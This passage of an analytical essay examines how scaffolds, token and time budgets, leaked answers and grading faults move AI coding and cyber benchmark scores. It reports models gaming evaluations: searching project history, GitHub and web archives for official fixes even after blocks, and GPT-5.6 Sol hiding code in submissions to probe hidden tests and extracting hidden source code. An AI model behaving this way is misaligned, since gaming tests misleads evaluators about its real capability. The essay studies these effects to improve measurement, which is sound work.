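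A more recent argument about hidden capability lacks this control. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang et al., 2026) presents a system that builds scaffolds automatically. To justify this, it compares five open-source scaffolds on SWE-bench Lite, all running GPT-4o. The best solved 147 of the 300 issues, and 184 were solved by at least one of the five. The paper calls the difference of 37 issues "scaffold-fixable headroom" because the same model solved them in another scaffold.

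But the 184 also comes from five attempts per issue, with an oracle to pick the winner. Five runs of the best scaffold would have solved more than 147 issues. If its failures shrank at the same rate as in the DeepSeek runs, five runs would solve about 174, which would account for 27 of the 37 extra issues. This is only a rough illustration, because the rate comes from a different model, and the DeepSeek runs used a high temperature that makes attempts vary more than usual.

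Hao and colleagues also note that only 52 issues were solved by all five scaffolds, and infer that each scaffold leads the model to solve different issues. Another 132 issues, or 44% of the benchmark, were solved by some scaffolds but not others. Random variation could produce a similar pattern. When AgentLens repeated one unchanged set-up five times, half of its scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others.

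In the missing experiment, researchers would run the best scaffold five times on every issue, count the issues solved at least once, and compare that number with the 184. If five different scaffolds still solved clearly more, that would be good evidence that different scaffolds let the model solve different tasks. An evaluator could then justify running several scaffolds when testing for a dangerous capability. Even so, no single system could achieve the combined score unless it could tell which scaffold's answer to use.

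### A gap that closed with more time

Time limits are one way that budgets can affect a comparison between scaffolds. Each task in Terminal-Bench has a time limit, and a slow scaffold will hit it more often. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's models in two scaffolds, Codex and Terminus-2, on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the benchmark. At the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points lower in Terminus-2 than in Codex, and GPT-5.4 mini scored about 30 points lower.

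They then extended the limits to 32 times their original length. The gap closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank to 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini.

Terminus-2, the plain scaffold, could reach almost the same score as Codex but needed longer to do so. Someone who saw only the scores at the standard limits could easily have concluded that Codex revealed 20 or 30 points of capability that Terminus-2 had missed. The scaffold was worth much less at the larger budget, unlike in the invented example used earlier to separate scaffold from budget, where it was worth more. Switching to Codex would therefore help an evaluator a lot under tight time limits but only a little under generous ones, at least for these models and tasks.

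The experiment doesn't establish why Terminus 2 is slower. More time also allows more tokens, so it may need more text to do the same work, or it may produce the same text more slowly. Only the first would show up in a comparison at equal token budgets. The result also doesn't explain gaps such as the one between Terminus-KIRA and Terminus 2 for Claude Opus 4.6, which ran out of time equally often with both.

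Time limits matter beyond this one comparison. More than half of all failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended because time ran out, with the share ranging from 18% of failures in Gemini CLI to 68% in Claude Code. These shares exclude the roughly 27% of all runs that Buchanan and colleagues discarded because of crashes, interrupted connections and similar faults. When time ran out, the grader still checked what the model had left behind, and 11.8% of the timed-out runs passed.

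### Token budgets in cyber tests

Cyber tasks give the clearest evidence that a larger budget alone can change a result. AISI worked with Irregular, a security company, on *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026). AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both condensed earlier material so that long runs could continue. Recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is usual in the field.

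In AISI's tests, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. The last few points are therefore expensive, but an attacker could still afford them. With a 50-million-token limit, runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

The budget affects estimates of task length even more strongly. AISI later estimated the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year's models was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. If one team had published the 2-hour figure and another later published the 14-hour figure with a new scaffold, readers might well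 have credited the scaffold with the whole increase.

AISI also found that the lowest token count among successful runs at each task grew nearly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

For software tasks, the gain from a larger token budget depends on the starting budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from the top of the usual range to their own limit added only 1.3 points on Terminal-Bench (7.3 to 10 million tokens) and 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro (16 to 30 million). But AISI reports a rise of about 25% on software tasks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. These results are compatible if most of the improvement comes at budgets that the more generous published tests already exceed. METR's finding that quadrupling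 the budget barely changed Opus 4.5's time horizon is also consistent with this. A correction for budget therefore has to cover the range between the old limit and the new one, and a general figure for "more compute" would be of little use.

How a system divides its tokens between attempts also matters. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs, each a tenth as long. At the largest total budget, splitting raised the average score from 65.7% to 72.0% on Terminal-Bench and from 67.3% to 70.1% on SWE-Bench Pro, assuming an oracle picked the best run. At most smaller budgets, one long run scored higher because the short runs ended before the model had made real progress. Newer models gained less from splitting, and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs on Terminal-Bench even at the largest budget.

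Two scaffolds aren't equivalent just because they use the same total number of tokens. If a new scaffold makes ten short attempts, the right control is the old scaffold with the same token total, tested both in one long run and split across ten short ones.

### Comparing whole curves

Testers can see these effects by plotting score against budget, using data from the same long runs. Comparing two scores at a single budget would have missed most of them.

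*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) does this for security tasks, measuring cost in dollars as well as tokens. The models had no information about their cost or token budgets, so the early part of a long run is a reasonable stand-in for a short run.

Testers need to treat failed runs consistently. If they leave out runs that hit the limit, a scaffold that often runs out of budget will look better than it is. The protocol in *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026) counts both these runs and invalid ones in the total, and handles infrastructure interruptions separately. It keeps one attempt for each task and set-up, "not the best retry".

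On a plot of score against budget, the vertical distance between two scaffolds' curves is the number of points the new scaffold adds at a given budget. The horizontal distance shows how many times as large a budget the old scaffold needs to reach the same score. If scores rise with the logarithm of the budget, either distance can be converted into the other. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so a scaffold that added 5 or 6 points at a fixed budget would raise the score about as much as doubling the tokens.

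The conversion doesn't work when the curves have different shapes. For GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench, the curves for Codex and Terminus-2 end at about the same height, but Codex gets there sooner, so it makes the model faster without noticeably extending what it can do. A new curve that levels off higher than the old one would be much better evidence of capability that the old scaffold couldn't reach on any budget. If the curves cross, the better scaffold depends on the budget, so a single figure for the gain would be arbitrary.

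McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as flat if, over the last doubling of the budget, the score was rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in budget. On Terminal-Bench, all six models were still above that threshold at 10 million tokens, and on AISI's CTF tasks, all ten were still above it at 50 million. The scores at the end of those curves are therefore lower bounds, and a gap between two scaffolds at that point could still grow or close.

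A flat curve may reflect the scaffold rather than a limit in the model. Without feedback, 92% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer, and only 8% used up their tokens. A scaffold that pushed the model to try a different approach might have made better use of the remaining tokens.

Irregular's measure, cost per success, helps evaluators choose a budget. It is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high at very small budgets because almost nothing succeeds, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once most of the extra money goes to runs that will fail anyway. AISI suggests testing near the lowest point to avoid overspending, which suits an estimate of what an attack would typically cost. But that budget can still be too small for the hardest tasks, so an evaluator who wants to know what a well-funded attacker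 could achieve should keep raising it until the success rate levels off.

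## How do leaked answers enter software-engineering scores?

A larger budget gives a model more time to work out an answer, but also more time to find one that somebody else has written. SWE-bench and its successors are exposed to this because nearly every task has a published solution, usually in the later history of the same project. An answer can get into a score by four routes:

- Training data: the model saw the fix before anyone tested it, and remembers some of it.
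- Task description: the issue text contains the fix, or enough of it to copy.
- The run: the model finds the fix while it is working, on the web or in files that the testers left in its environment.
- The scaffold: the builders put solutions or tests into the software around the model, on purpose or by accident.

A benchmark's makers can keep tasks out of training data by keeping them private. But *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) points out that the makers can't promise that no model will ever look up an answer, because that depends on the model, the scaffold and the access each tester allows.

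### When a leak raises the scores but not the gain

When the same model is run with an old scaffold and a better one, solutions it memorised in training raise both scores, so their effect cancels when we subtract one score from the other. This kind of contamination is therefore usually not a good reason to distrust the gain from the better scaffold, though people often cite contamination as one.

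To see when this fails, suppose that a share c of the tasks has leaked and that these tasks are otherwise as hard as the rest. Let a₁ and a₂ be the solve rates of the old and new scaffolds on clean tasks, and m₁ and m₂ their solve rates on leaked tasks. Then

raw gain = (1 − c) × (a₂ − a₁) + c × (m₂ − m₁)

The leak distorts the gain only if the new scaffold improves the score on leaked tasks by a different amount than on clean ones. In this invented example, 20% of the tasks have leaked, and the new scaffold raises the solve rate on clean tasks from 30% to 50%:

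| Effect of the leak | Old scaffold | New scaffold | Raw gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 50% | 20 |
| Adds 20 points on leaked tasks in both scaffolds | 34% | 54% | 20 |
| Makes the model solve every leaked task in both scaffolds | 44% | 60% | 16 |
| Makes the model solve every leaked task, but only in the new scaffold | 30% | 60% | 30 |

In the third row, contamination makes the new scaffold look less useful than it is, because the old one already gets full marks on the leaked tasks. In the last row, a third of the raw gain comes from the leak.

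Contamination inflates the gain from giving the same model a new scaffold when that scaffold gives it better access to the answer. The scaffold might help the model use its memory by letting it test a half-remembered fix until it works. It can also let the model look up the answer. A scaffold that fetches a few files and requests one reply gives the model no way to search, but a scaffold with a command line does. CAIS collected runs in which models used this ability to find existing fixes in a project's history or online.

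The subtraction also fails if the model changed between the two tests, because the newer model may have seen more of the solutions in training or may be better at finding them.

### What models remember

The most detailed evidence of memorisation comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), which explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark it had created in 2024. OpenAI first became suspicious when its own model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, from the Django web framework, the hidden tests required a parameter that the issue didn't ask for. The model's reasoning included the parameter's name and a guess that Django had added it in version 4.1 or 4.2, which is the kind of detail that release notes contain.

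OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had each task's identifier, description, official fix and tests, and it could use 15 turns to adjust its prompts in response to the replies. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each reply revealed. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much to the model, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

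Of the three published examples, Gemini's is the most convincing. Given little more than the identifier of a Django task, Gemini reproduced the substance of the issue, the old and new versions of a rule for checking user names, and the line numbers of the change. GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function shouldn't query the database when the user name is missing. It named the right function and wrote the developers' condition exactly, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention.

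Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced several lines of code and a comment from the Astropy project word for word. The official fix deleted those lines, so they belong to the old code that a model is given during the task. The reproduced text shows that Opus 4.5 had learned the project well, but is weaker evidence that it had learned the fix.

OpenAI concludes that all the frontier models it tested were trained on at least some of the problems and solutions, and the examples support this. But OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks the models had memorized or how many points this added to their scores. A model that recites a fix under persistent questioning also might not recall it while fixing the bug.

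OpenAI found evidence that models are more likely to solve problems they have seen, because they know details that the tests require but the issue leaves out. Memorization should therefore help most on badly specified tasks, and many of the tasks that models still fail have faulty tests.

None of this shows whether a better scaffold brings out more of what a model remembers. To find out, researchers could run the old and new scaffolds on two sets of similar tasks, one from before the model's training cutoff and one from after. A much larger gain on the older tasks would suggest that memory contributed.

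Dan and colleagues cite *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) among earlier work suggesting that models may have memorised popular projects and their fixes. Their repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro doesn't solve this problem, because its public fixes are older than the models they tested, and cutting off the network can't remove what a model learned in training.

SWE-Bench Pro may still be less affected by memorisation. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases when it probed models on that benchmark, and no model produced a complete official fix word for word. OpenAI recommended the benchmark for that reason, but has since estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

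### Solutions in the task description

People who report a bug sometimes suggest a fix, and the suggestion then becomes part of the task. Dan and colleagues note that *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to some patches that pass because the issue text already contains the solution. That finding concerns an older benchmark and shouldn't be applied directly to newer ones, whose makers often write the task descriptions themselves.

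Task descriptions can also leak answers. Dan and colleagues judged this to be the main fault in 22 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. One description identified which error-handling block to change in an encrypted mail program. The repaired version specifies only which errors the program should raise.

A fair task description must state every behaviour that the hidden tests check, so it is hard to say exactly when one gives too much away. The engineers who reviewed the suspected faults left 45 tasks unchanged because the suspicion was wrong, and 26 of those tasks had been suspected of leaking the solution.

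Even if a model solved all 22 tasks only because of the leak, the leak could have raised its score by only 3 points. The effect should also mostly cancel in a comparison of two scaffolds, because both show the model the same description. It would not cancel if the older scaffold cut off long instructions and so hid the leaked part.

### Answers found during the run

*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) reports that a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend at Poolside, a company that trains coding models. The new score, about 64%, would have topped the leaderboard. Staff were suspicious because scores on other benchmarks hadn't jumped. When they investigated, they found that the model's environment contained both the project as it stood before the fix and its later history, which the model had learned to search.

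Removing the history didn't end the problem, because models also looked for the fixes on GitHub and, when the testers blocked it, in web archives and package registries. Some of these searches failed. Poolside's model was still in training, so its jump in score didn't come from a better scaffold, but a sudden rise on a single benchmark is a useful warning sign for scaffolds too.

Models seem to have rarely succeeded in looking up answers on SWE-bench Verified in 2025. CAISI reviewed the logs of five models that each attempted 498 of the benchmark's tasks once. The models had internet access so that they could install software. OpenAI's o3 read a newer version of the code and used it to solve two tasks, which added 0.4 percentage points to its score. CAISI found no such case for GPT-5, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 or DeepSeek's R1-0528. Opus 4 opened some later changes in project histories, but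 never the official fix for the task it was working on.

CAISI used a model to search the logs and had people confirm the successful cases, so the review may have missed some. The low count still makes lookups an unlikely explanation for gains made in 2024, such as GPT-4 Turbo's in SWE-agent, even though the new scaffold gave the model far more freedom to search.

For some newer models, the effect is much larger. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports tests by Cursor, which makes coding software. Cursor ran models on SWE-Bench Pro in its standard set-up and in a strict one that removed the project's history and allowed network access only to package registries. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% in the strict set-up, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Cursor has some interest in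 finding fault with public benchmarks because it has a private one, but its own model's score fell the most.

Jain also gives scores on SWE-bench Multilingual at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how much a model thinks before it acts. With these, we can compare gains as well as scores:

| Change | Gain in the standard set-up (points) | Gain in the strict set-up (points) |
|---|---|---|
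| Opus 4.8, low to maximum effort | 11.7 | 7.7 |
| Opus 4.7, low to maximum effort | 8.9 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.5, medium to extra-high effort | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, both at maximum effort | 14.8 | 6.0 |

These changes show that leaked answers don't always cancel out when scores are compared, although none of the changes is a new scaffold. About a third of Opus 4.8's gain from extra effort disappears in the strict set-up, which suggests that the model spent part of that effort finding leaked answers. The strict set-up also removes 60% of the gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8. The difference for GPT-5.5 is small enough that it could be due to chance.

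A scaffold's prompt can also change how often a model looks for answers. Jain notes that attempts became more common when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping, an instruction that a builder might add for good reasons. In early tests, Adams and colleagues told their model not to use online solutions or copy from the project's history, and attempts became less common but didn't stop.

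Angulo and colleagues don't count instructions against looking up answers as a safeguard, because a test's integrity shouldn't depend on whether the model obeys. They are right if the goal is to certify a score. Adams and colleagues have a different reason for the instruction. Testers can fairly penalise a lookup once they have told the model that it counts as cheating.

### How many points a lookup is worth

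A model often looks up answers that it could have worked out, so the number of lookups greatly overstates their effect on its score. According to Jain, Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-Bench Pro, or about 55% of all tasks, yet its score fell by only 14 points in the strict set-up.

Dan and colleagues found that an unnamed frontier model had copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, about two-thirds.

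Opus 4.8 would have scored about 32% if evaluators had counted every lookup as a failure, and 87% if they had ignored the lookups. It scored 73% in the rerun. Counting lookups as failures is a reasonable penalty on a leaderboard, but it badly underestimates what the model can do, so an evaluator who wants to measure capability should close the leak and rerun the test.

Even a rerun can overstate the effect of leaked answers. Cursor's strict set-up removed a project's older history along with the later changes, and programmers legitimately use older history to understand code. Part of the 14-point drop may come from losing that history.

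Some results also change by chance, but this can't explain the largest drops. Dan and colleagues report that in *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, another repaired version of the benchmark, 186 of one model's passes became failures when they blocked the leaks, while only 15 failures became passes. Chance alone should produce about the same number of changes in each direction.

The best-known corrected score is harder to verify. Secondary accounts say that IQuest-Coder-V1's developer first claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, that 24.4% of the runs had copied the answer from the project's history, and that the corrected score was 76.2%. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) gives 76.2% but doesn't mention 81.4% or a correction. If the accounts are accurate, the score fell by only 5 points even though about a quarter of the runs had copied an answer, which fits the other cases.

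Models look up answers at rates that vary too much for testers to subtract a standard amount from every score. When Dan and colleagues left the network open for Claude Opus 5, 5% of its runs contacted sites that host code. In Cursor's test, the earlier Opus 4.8 found the fix on the web in 57% of runs. The set-ups differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show that Opus 5 is less prone to looking up answers. It supports the argument by Angulo and colleagues that testers should record what happened in each run and publish it with the score, since a general label on the benchmark can't capture these differences.

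Many test environments still have these leaks. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found that the official versions of all four agentic benchmarks it used were vulnerable to some degree, through project history or web searches. Poolside removed the leaked history before running its tests, and its review of the runs found no significant cheating. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models retrieved fixes from project history during early runs on SWE-bench Verified, until the researchers removed that history. Epoch AI avoids both kinds of leak on that benchmark by blocking network access and deleting all history after the date of the issue.

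### Answers supplied by the scaffold

Kapoor and colleagues had warned that a scaffold could in principle contain a table of answers. Someone later submitted one that came close. By May 2026 the maintainers of Terminal-Bench had published a notice about three scaffolds on their leaderboard:

- OB-1, from a company called OpenBlock, had encrypted solutions stored inside its program. The maintainers removed it from the leaderboard, and OpenBlock later apologised in public. It had also changed the time limits in an earlier submission, and said that it hadn't known this was cheating.
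- Pilot, from QuantFlow, uploaded each task's tests as part of its set-up. QuantFlow said that this was an accident from adapting its internal testing code. The maintainers removed the entry and invited the company to submit again.
- ForgeCode begins each run by writing a file of notes for the model. In several runs, it fetched the solution from the internet and put it in the notes. The maintainers changed the score of those runs to zero, and their notice gives no explanation from the company.

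The maintainers distinguish cheating, in which a submitter alters the benchmark or gives the scaffold information about particular tasks, from reward hacking, in which the model exploits a loophole. Submitters must now provide a full record of every successful run. A model reviews these records for reward hacking, and submitters can challenge its decisions.

When the builders of a new scaffold put the answers into it, subtracting the old scaffold's score doesn't remove their effect, because the old scaffold doesn't contain them. Every point the answers add counts towards the raw gain, even though the model's weights are unchanged. An accidental leak inflates the gain just as much as a deliberate one.

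ForgeCode's result shows how easily people can misread such a gain. *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a web post from April 2026, compared scaffolds that all ran Claude Opus 4.6. ForgeCode scored 81.8% and Claude Code 58.0%, and the post concluded that "the harness is everything". The Terminal-Bench notice doesn't state how many of ForgeCode's runs the maintainers rescored or which model those runs used, so it doesn't show how much of the 24-point gap came from fetched solutions. Without ForgeCode, the largest gap in the list is still 17 points.

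### Is searching part of the job?

Real programmers often search the web, so a test without web access arguably measures an artificial kind of programming. Adams and colleagues describe a Terminal-Bench graphics task on which a model found a small program on its author's website. The program had inspired the task but wasn't a direct copy of the solution. They argue that recognising a similar problem someone has already solved is an important engineering skill, and that this case can't simply be dismissed as cheating.

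The objection is right that finding a fix a project's maintainers have already made is a useful skill. In a real job, it is often the best possible result, and a model has no clear reason to avoid it unless told to. For measurement, NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, deliberately sets aside whether the model should have known better and considers only whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent.

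Evaluators who use SWE-bench usually want to measure whether a model can fix a bug that nobody has fixed yet. A programmer facing such a bug can read documentation, old discussions and similar code, but can't read a fix that hasn't been written. So the fairest rule is to allow any source that existed when someone reported the bug and hide everything later. Under that rule, the model in the graphics task did nothing wrong, because it had found related work and not the answer.

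Testers can apply this rule to a project's history, as Epoch AI does, but not easily to the live web. Blocking the network takes away legitimate help, and some tasks can't be solved without a download. If a new scaffold's main improvement is a good search tool, a test without network access will hide a real gain, while a test with full access will also count any gain from leaked answers.

Jain prefers tasks from private projects for this reason. If the fix has never been public, the model can search as freely as a programmer would, and testers can count the improvement from a better search tool as part of the scaffold's gain.

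## How much can changed grading or task selection move a score?

A score can also rise when the model and scaffold stay the same. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4o in the Agentless scaffold scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset OpenAI released in August 2024. If another team had scored 33.2% on the subset with a new scaffold and compared that with the old 16%, readers would probably have credited the scaffold with a 17-point gain.

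Three kinds of change can produce such a rise:

- The grader accepts more wrong answers, because its tests are too weak to catch them.
- The grader stops rejecting right answers, because someone has repaired tests that were too strict.
- The benchmark drops tasks, so the score divides the solved tasks by a smaller total.

None of these changes is evidence that a scaffold brought out hidden capability, even if it makes the benchmark more accurate.

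### Why GPT-4o's score doubled

OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 random SWE-bench tasks, with three developers on each, for unclear descriptions and tests that might reject valid solutions. In one task, a user of the scikit-learn library complains that a function ignores one of its settings. The hidden test requires a warning in the exact words that the project's developers agreed on later, in a discussion the model never sees, so a sensible fix could still fail.

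OpenAI removed a task if any of the three developers reported a severe problem with it. This rule removed 68.3% of the tasks, which OpenAI acknowledges was probably too many. About 540 tasks were left, and 500 of them became SWE-bench Verified.

We can estimate how GPT-4o did on the tasks that OpenAI removed. If it solved 33.2% of the surviving 31.7% and 16% overall, then

16% = 0.317 × 33.2% + 0.683 × x

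which gives x ≈ 8%. So the removed tasks were much harder to pass, but not all impossible. If every one of them had been impossible, the score on the rest would have been about 50%. The estimate is rough, because each score comes from a single run.

The subset also has a smaller share of long tasks: developers estimated that fewer than 10% would take over an hour, compared with about 22% of the original tasks. OpenAI therefore compared tasks of similar estimated difficulty, averaging over several scaffolds, and found that scores rose within difficulty levels too. An easier mix of tasks can't explain that, so at least part of the rise came from removing unfair tasks.

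### What dropping tasks does to a gain

Removing broken tasks can change the measured gain from a real improvement in the scaffold. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks are impossible to pass, and a new scaffold raises the solve rate on the other half from 30% to 50%. The score on the full benchmark rises from 15% to 25%, a gain of 10 points. The 20-point gain on the sound tasks is a better measure of the scaffold's effect. But subtracting the old score on the full benchmark from the new score on the sound tasks gives 35 points, which overstates the gain on either set.

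Testers naturally look for faults in the tasks their system failed, and dropping only failed tasks can never lower a score. Suppose a system solves 60 of 100 tasks, and the testers find that 10 of the 40 failures come from faulty tasks. Dropping those 10 raises the score to 60 out of 90, or 67%. If they had also checked the successes and dropped 10 faulty tasks there, the score would be 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. People who don't know which tasks the new scaffold failed should therefore choose which tasks to exclude. This also applies to the InterCode-CTF tasks that some teams exclude as unsolvable.

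In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect tasks from 168 benchmarks for unclear instructions, faulty environments and bad grading. Dropping the tasks it flagged raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, without any new runs. Human reviewers fully agreed with 92% of a sample of 25 serious faults from SWE-bench Verified, so most of those exclusions were probably justified. Precision was lower elsewhere, at 73% for 56 serious faults sampled from 12 benchmarks. A team that relied on the automated flags would therefore drop some sound tasks too.

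### Tests that reject correct solutions

Careful screening in 2024 didn't remove every unfair test from SWE-bench Verified. In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks. That rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. But those 82 tasks alone make up about 16% of the benchmark, more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had earlier estimated.

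The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular way of writing the fix. In a task from the pylint project, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One task from the SymPy mathematics library describes a single bug, but its tests also check the fixes for two others.

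If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no system could legitimately score above about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so strict tests could have hidden most of the gain from a much better scaffold. A few of the faulty tasks can be passed, though, partly because some models have memorized details from the published fixes.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026 after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI models under human supervision found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken (27.4%), while software engineers found 249 (34.1%). From these two counts, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

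Here too, some "broken" tasks can still be passed. If all 30% were impossible, no score could exceed 70%, yet the best reported score had already reached 80.3%. Leaked answers may explain some of the difference, but the 30% also includes tasks whose tests are too weak to reject some wrong solutions. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the model-assisted review. Removing or repairing the broken tasks would therefore raise scores in some cases and lower them in others.

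Terminal-Bench 2.0 also needed repairs. Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of its 89 tasks and released the repaired tasks as version 2.1. The scores of 19 systems rose by as much as 12 points, but their ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.958). If there were no ties, that correlation corresponds to a typical move of one or two places.

A stable ranking is more reassuring to someone choosing a system than to someone measuring a gain. If one system rises by 12 points and the one below it rises by 2, they stay in the same order but the gap grows by 10 points. A 12-point rise is larger than many scaffold effects in controlled comparisons, so a new scaffold's score on version 2.1 shouldn't be compared with an old scaffold's score on version 2.0.

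Grading faults can also affect one scaffold more than another. In the SWE-Bench Pro experiment with three scaffolds, Dan and colleagues found that Pi and OpenCode gave the model a different version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, from the one the grader used. In 13 runs, the model rebuilt a component with the scaffold's version and the grader then crashed, so those runs counted as failures. These failures had almost no effect on scores from thousands of runs, but a similar mismatch on more tasks could make a scaffold look worse than it is, and the higher score after fixing it would look like better elicitation.

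### Tests that accept wrong solutions

A project's developers write tests to check their own fix, and those tests may miss mistakes that someone else would make. One SWE-bench task requires a curve-fitting function to handle missing data in either of two inputs. The original test covers only the case where both inputs have missing data, so a patch that crashed when just one did passed.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests and looked for patches that behaved differently from the developers' own fix. Two experienced testers then reviewed each disagreement. The team also repaired the part of the grader that reads test results from a log, which had been misreading some test names. The new tests and the repair together exposed 345 wrong patches that had counted as solutions on SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified, but the leading system's score on SWE-bench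 Verified fell only from 55.0% to 53.6%.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, had a model write plausible but wrong patches and then write tests to catch them. They ran the strengthened tests on 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, all from the 30 highest-ranked systems, and rejected 2,184 of them, or about 20%. The average score fell by 14.6 points, and the top system dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving from first place to fifth.

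When the team inspected all 500 tasks by hand, they found 53 with new tests that were too strict because they were tied to the developers' own solution, and corrected them. The paper treats this as a false-rejection rate of 10.6%. But as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out, 53 out of 500 is a share of tasks, and the share of valid patches that the tests reject could be quite different. Leaving out the 53 tasks instead of correcting them gives an average fall of 11.2 points. The size of the score correction therefore depends a good deal on judgments about a small number of tests.

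Some of the remaining tests are also debatable, because it isn't always clear whether a test catches an incomplete fix or demands something nobody asked for. One task asks for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program. The strengthened test tries a password stored as a number, and 25 patches fail because they don't convert it to text. A careful programmer would probably handle this case. But if the issue never mentions such passwords, the test also resembles the ones OpenAI calls unfair for checking behaviour the description leaves out.

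*UTBoost*'s extra tests rejected only about 1% of the same 11,041 patches. Manual checks give figures in between. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises two such studies. One found that 12.75% of the patches from SWE-agent with GPT-4 were wrong but passed. The other found that 7.8% of the passing patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified were wrong. I think roughly 10% is a plausible figure for this benchmark, but it is very uncertain because the studies used different systems and standards.

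Project maintainers require more of a patch than correctness. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass SWE-bench, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

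METR's study is better evidence about how useful the patches are than about how many bugs the models can fix. Maintainers reject some working code because it is badly written or doesn't fit the project, so the result doesn't mean that half of all SWE-bench successes are false. The models also had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually get comments and revise their work, and METR doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit on what the models can do.

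### One set of runs and three time horizons

How graders treat cheating can change a result even more than the strength of the tests. The clearest example is METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reported the result as a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR starts with over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and security, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The curve has the form

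P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

Before it fits the curve, METR has to decide what to do with runs in which the model cheated, by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden method. In some of its attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in an intermediate submission to find out what the hidden tests contained. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. The estimate depends heavily on how METR counts those runs:

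| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest of the three estimates is more than 20 times the lowest, though all come from the same model and the same runs. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement, and it regards all values above 16 hours as unreliable because its tasks are too short to test them.

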